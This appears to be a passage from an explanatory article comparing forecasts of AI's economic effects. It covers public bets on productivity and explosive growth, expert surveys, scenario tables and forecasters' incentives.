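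### Whether the errors run in opposite directions

When these forecasts were wrong, they mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests and overestimated how fast it would enter everyday use. Acemoglu said in July 2026 that the models had improved faster than he expected but that useful applications had developed sluggishly. One reason for this pattern is that a developer can fix a model's faults within months and everyone can test the new version at once, as Caplan found. But a job includes tasks that weren't in the test, as Hinton found.

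There are exceptions, including some forecasts that overestimated capability. Musk was too optimistic about what Tesla's cars could do. In 2024 he also said that AI would probably be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and by December 2025 he was saying that AGI could arrive in 2026. Some forecasts of adoption were too slow, as few people in 2022 expected a chatbot to have hundreds of millions of users within three years.

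The famous forecasts are also a biased sample. If 200 commentators each make ten forecasts and are right 90% of the time, they still produce 200 failures, so either side could compile a long list of the other's mistakes. People remember Hinton's remark because he is eminent and was very wrong. A fair comparison would collect forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes and then score all of them.

A list of settled forecasts will make sceptics look worse than they are, especially when their deadlines are far away. Someone who bets that AI won't do something by 2029 can lose at any time but cannot win until 2029. Caplan's bet looked lost within months, but if GPT-4 had failed his exams, the bet would still be open and nobody would count it as a success for the sceptics. The bias works against optimists when they name an early date, because their forecasts can fail while slower ones are still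 open.

### Bets still open

Several bets will give better evidence, because the participants fixed the terms in advance.

| Bet | The optimist wins if | Deadline | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett against Caplan | AI gets an A− or better on five of six exams | 30 January 2029 | Caplan expects to lose |
| Brynjolfsson against Gordon | American productivity grows by more than 1.8% a year on average | End of 2029 | 2.3% a year so far |
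| MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen against Moll and Ho | American GDP per person rises at least 15% above its earlier peak within a year | End of 2033 | Nowhere near 15% |
| Barnett against Sanders | World output or energy use exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak | 1 January 2043 | Nowhere near 130% |

#### Gordon and Brynjolfsson on productivity

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, has long argued that recent inventions matter less than those of a century ago. Brynjolfsson expected AI to produce a boom in the 2020s, and the two made a bet. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, by Brynjolfsson's co-author and business partner Andrew McAfee, gives the terms. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity in private business outside farming grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Gordon pointed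 out that it had grown by only 1.1% a year in the 2010s.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts average growth at 2.3% a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026. For Gordon to win, growth over the remaining three and a quarter years would have to average less than about

(1.018^10 / 1.023^6.75)^(1/3.25) − 1 = 0.8% a year

Brynjolfsson would therefore win even if growth fell back to its 2010s rate, unless statisticians revise the past figures down substantially. Metaculus' *Long Bets series*, with only 14 forecasters, gives his side a 66% chance, which looks too low on these figures.

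If Brynjolfsson wins, it would show that Gordon was wrong about productivity, but not that AI was the reason. In early 2026 Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity had grown by 2.7% in 2025 and wrote in the Financial Times that the United States was entering a "harvest phase", in which earlier investment in AI begins to pay off. According to Fortune (2026), he also cautioned that confirming the trend would take several more periods of sustained growth. Daniel Rock, who wrote the J-curve paper with him, told McAfee that any effect of AI now visible in the statistics probably comes from the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is too new to show up.

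#### Moll's bet on explosive growth

Ben Moll put money on his view that bottlenecks would prevent explosive growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, which the parties agreed in August. Samuel Albanie, Tom Cohen and the philosopher William MacAskill staked $60,000 in total against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real American GDP per person is at least 15% above its highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier. Growth is measured from the previous peak so that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The population figure includes only humans, even if official statistics later count AI systems too.

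At these odds, the optimists break even on average if the chance of such growth is 20%. By accepting, they showed that they thought the chance was at least about that high. Moll and Ho showed that they thought it was lower, but the bet does not show how much lower. It also does not fully test Moll and Imas's essay, in which they called growth above 10% extremely unlikely. Moll would still win his bet if GDP per person grew by 14% every year for seven years, reaching 2.5 times its starting level.

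Some of the longer bets are less precise. Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet* gives the terms of Barnett's bet with Ted Sanders, and Caplan was ready to bet against Barnett on the same theme. Caplan has also bet that AI will not dramatically change the world economy by the end of 2044. His opponent, Holden Karnofsky, thinks it may, for better or worse. According to *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if Caplan judges it plausible that one of the agreed conditions came true, so the result depends partly on Caplan's honesty.

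### What economists and AI experts expect now

Bets attract people with strong views. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) instead ran a survey for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 forecasters with very good records, and 401 members of the public. Respondents gave overall forecasts for the American economy, then forecasts that assumed each of three levels of AI capability in 2030.

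- **Slow progress.** AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate progress.** AI can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid progress.** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

In the survey summarized in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists on average gave slow AI progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. An ability counts toward a scenario only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. Some of these forecasts may already be out of date. METR estimated in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had come close to the software part of the slow scenario, four years early.

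The median forecast in every group was for annual GDP growth of 2.5%, compared with about 2% in typical government and private forecasts. Even assuming rapid progress, economists expected growth of only 3.5%. They also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and the experts as a whole attributed about half of that fall to AI.

The 3.5% figure implies very strong bottlenecks, very slow adoption or both. If the economy grew 3.5% a year instead of 2% from 2030 to 2050, it would end up about a third larger. In the simple bottleneck formula, with an elasticity of substitution of one half, making a quarter of the economy almost free would be enough to produce that gain, and in this scenario AI would already be better than people at most tasks in 2030. Some economists may have had good reasons for their answers, such as regulation, but others may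 simply have stayed close to familiar growth rates. Their forecasts varied much more in this scenario than in general.

Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree about long-run growth mainly because they disagree about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. The researchers contrast this with the economist Tom Cunningham's view that the pace of AI progress was the main source of disagreement. If the survey is right, a breakthrough in mathematics should change many people's capability forecasts without changing their growth forecasts very much.

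#### A collection of growth forecasts

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, from Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points to 30 points. Twelve are below 3 points, and the other two are 18 and 30. The lower estimates start from savings on today's tasks, while the two high ones come from models in which machines eventually do nearly all the work.

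The list is useful, but some entries measure total factor productivity and others GDP, and they cover different countries and periods. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) calculates that the gap between the lowest and highest estimates approaches a quadrillion dollars by 2035. Much of that gap lies between Acemoglu's estimate and the 30% figure, which is the output of a model from Epoch AI. The model's lead author, Ege Erdil, wrote that "i don't personally predict 30% mean annual gdp growth" in the United States over the next ten years.

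#### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their three scenarios, so no outcome can prove the scenarios wrong as forecasts, but they are useful for comparing assumptions.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth over the year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

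In the substantial scenario, growth averages about 4% a year, twice the normal rate, and reaches 5.4% by 2030. That is more than the 4.7% growth in the best year of the dot-com boom. Growth in the extreme scenario would probably be just enough for MacAskill's side to win the bet against Moll. The table gives growth as a logarithmic change, so the extreme scenario's 15.4% is 16.6% in ordinary terms, or about 16% per person if the population grows by half a percent.

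The extreme scenario is also the only one in which unemployment reaches 10 to 20%, the range Amodei suggested in 2025 was possible within five years. The three scenarios hardly differ before 2028, so today's figures cannot show which one the economy is following.

Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults how capable AI would be by 2030, how much people would use it and how much time it would save. When they put the answers into their model, the median result was 5.3% growth. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public directly about growth, the median forecast was 2.5%. The difference may come partly from the model, because its other settings came from the substantial scenario. People who expect AI to be very capable may also not have worked out what that would mean for the economy.

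#### Patel and Erdil

Dwarkesh Patel, who had argued in February that AI still lacked abilities employers need, changed his mind in November 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was the speed of progress in mathematics. That was a good reason to shorten a forecast about research ability, but proving theorems doesn't test whether AI can learn a job over several months. His main complaint about the models he tried at work was that they couldn't learn this way.

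Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Patel's and Erdil's forecasts are closer than they look, because AI could match the best experts in 2030 and still leave people with a lot of work in 2035. Patel's forecast will be easier to check than Erdil's, if people can agree on what it means to match an expert in every field.

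### What forecasters stand to gain

Company leaders have an obvious reason to promise a lot, because they need investors to pay for the next model. Warnings can also attract investors, since a technology that might put a fifth of workers out of a job sounds valuable. Investors profit when others adopt their view of what a share is worth. Governments benefit from optimism too, because faster growth makes future deficits look smaller. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that in February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office included AI's effect on productivity in its main forecast for the first time. It warns that present policies will cost far more if the gains don't arrive.

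Critics have incentives as well. Marcus has written books and a newsletter about the failings of AI, and readers who subscribe for that may not want to hear that the models have improved. Economists who advise companies are not neutral either. Brynjolfsson, Rock and McAfee helped found Workhelix, which sells help with adopting AI, and McAfee's post about the bet invites readers to contact the firm. An academic with nothing to sell may still prefer a forecast near the consensus, because being wrong with everyone else does little harm to a reputation.

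These motives are a reason to check forecasts and to give more weight to people who speak against their own interests. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that AI will get "really, really good" but will enter the economy "more slowly" than people think. Caplan published the exam results that damaged his bet. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median AI company employee gave the same 2.5% growth forecast as the median economist, which suggests that the companies' incentives influence their staff less than their leaders' public statements.
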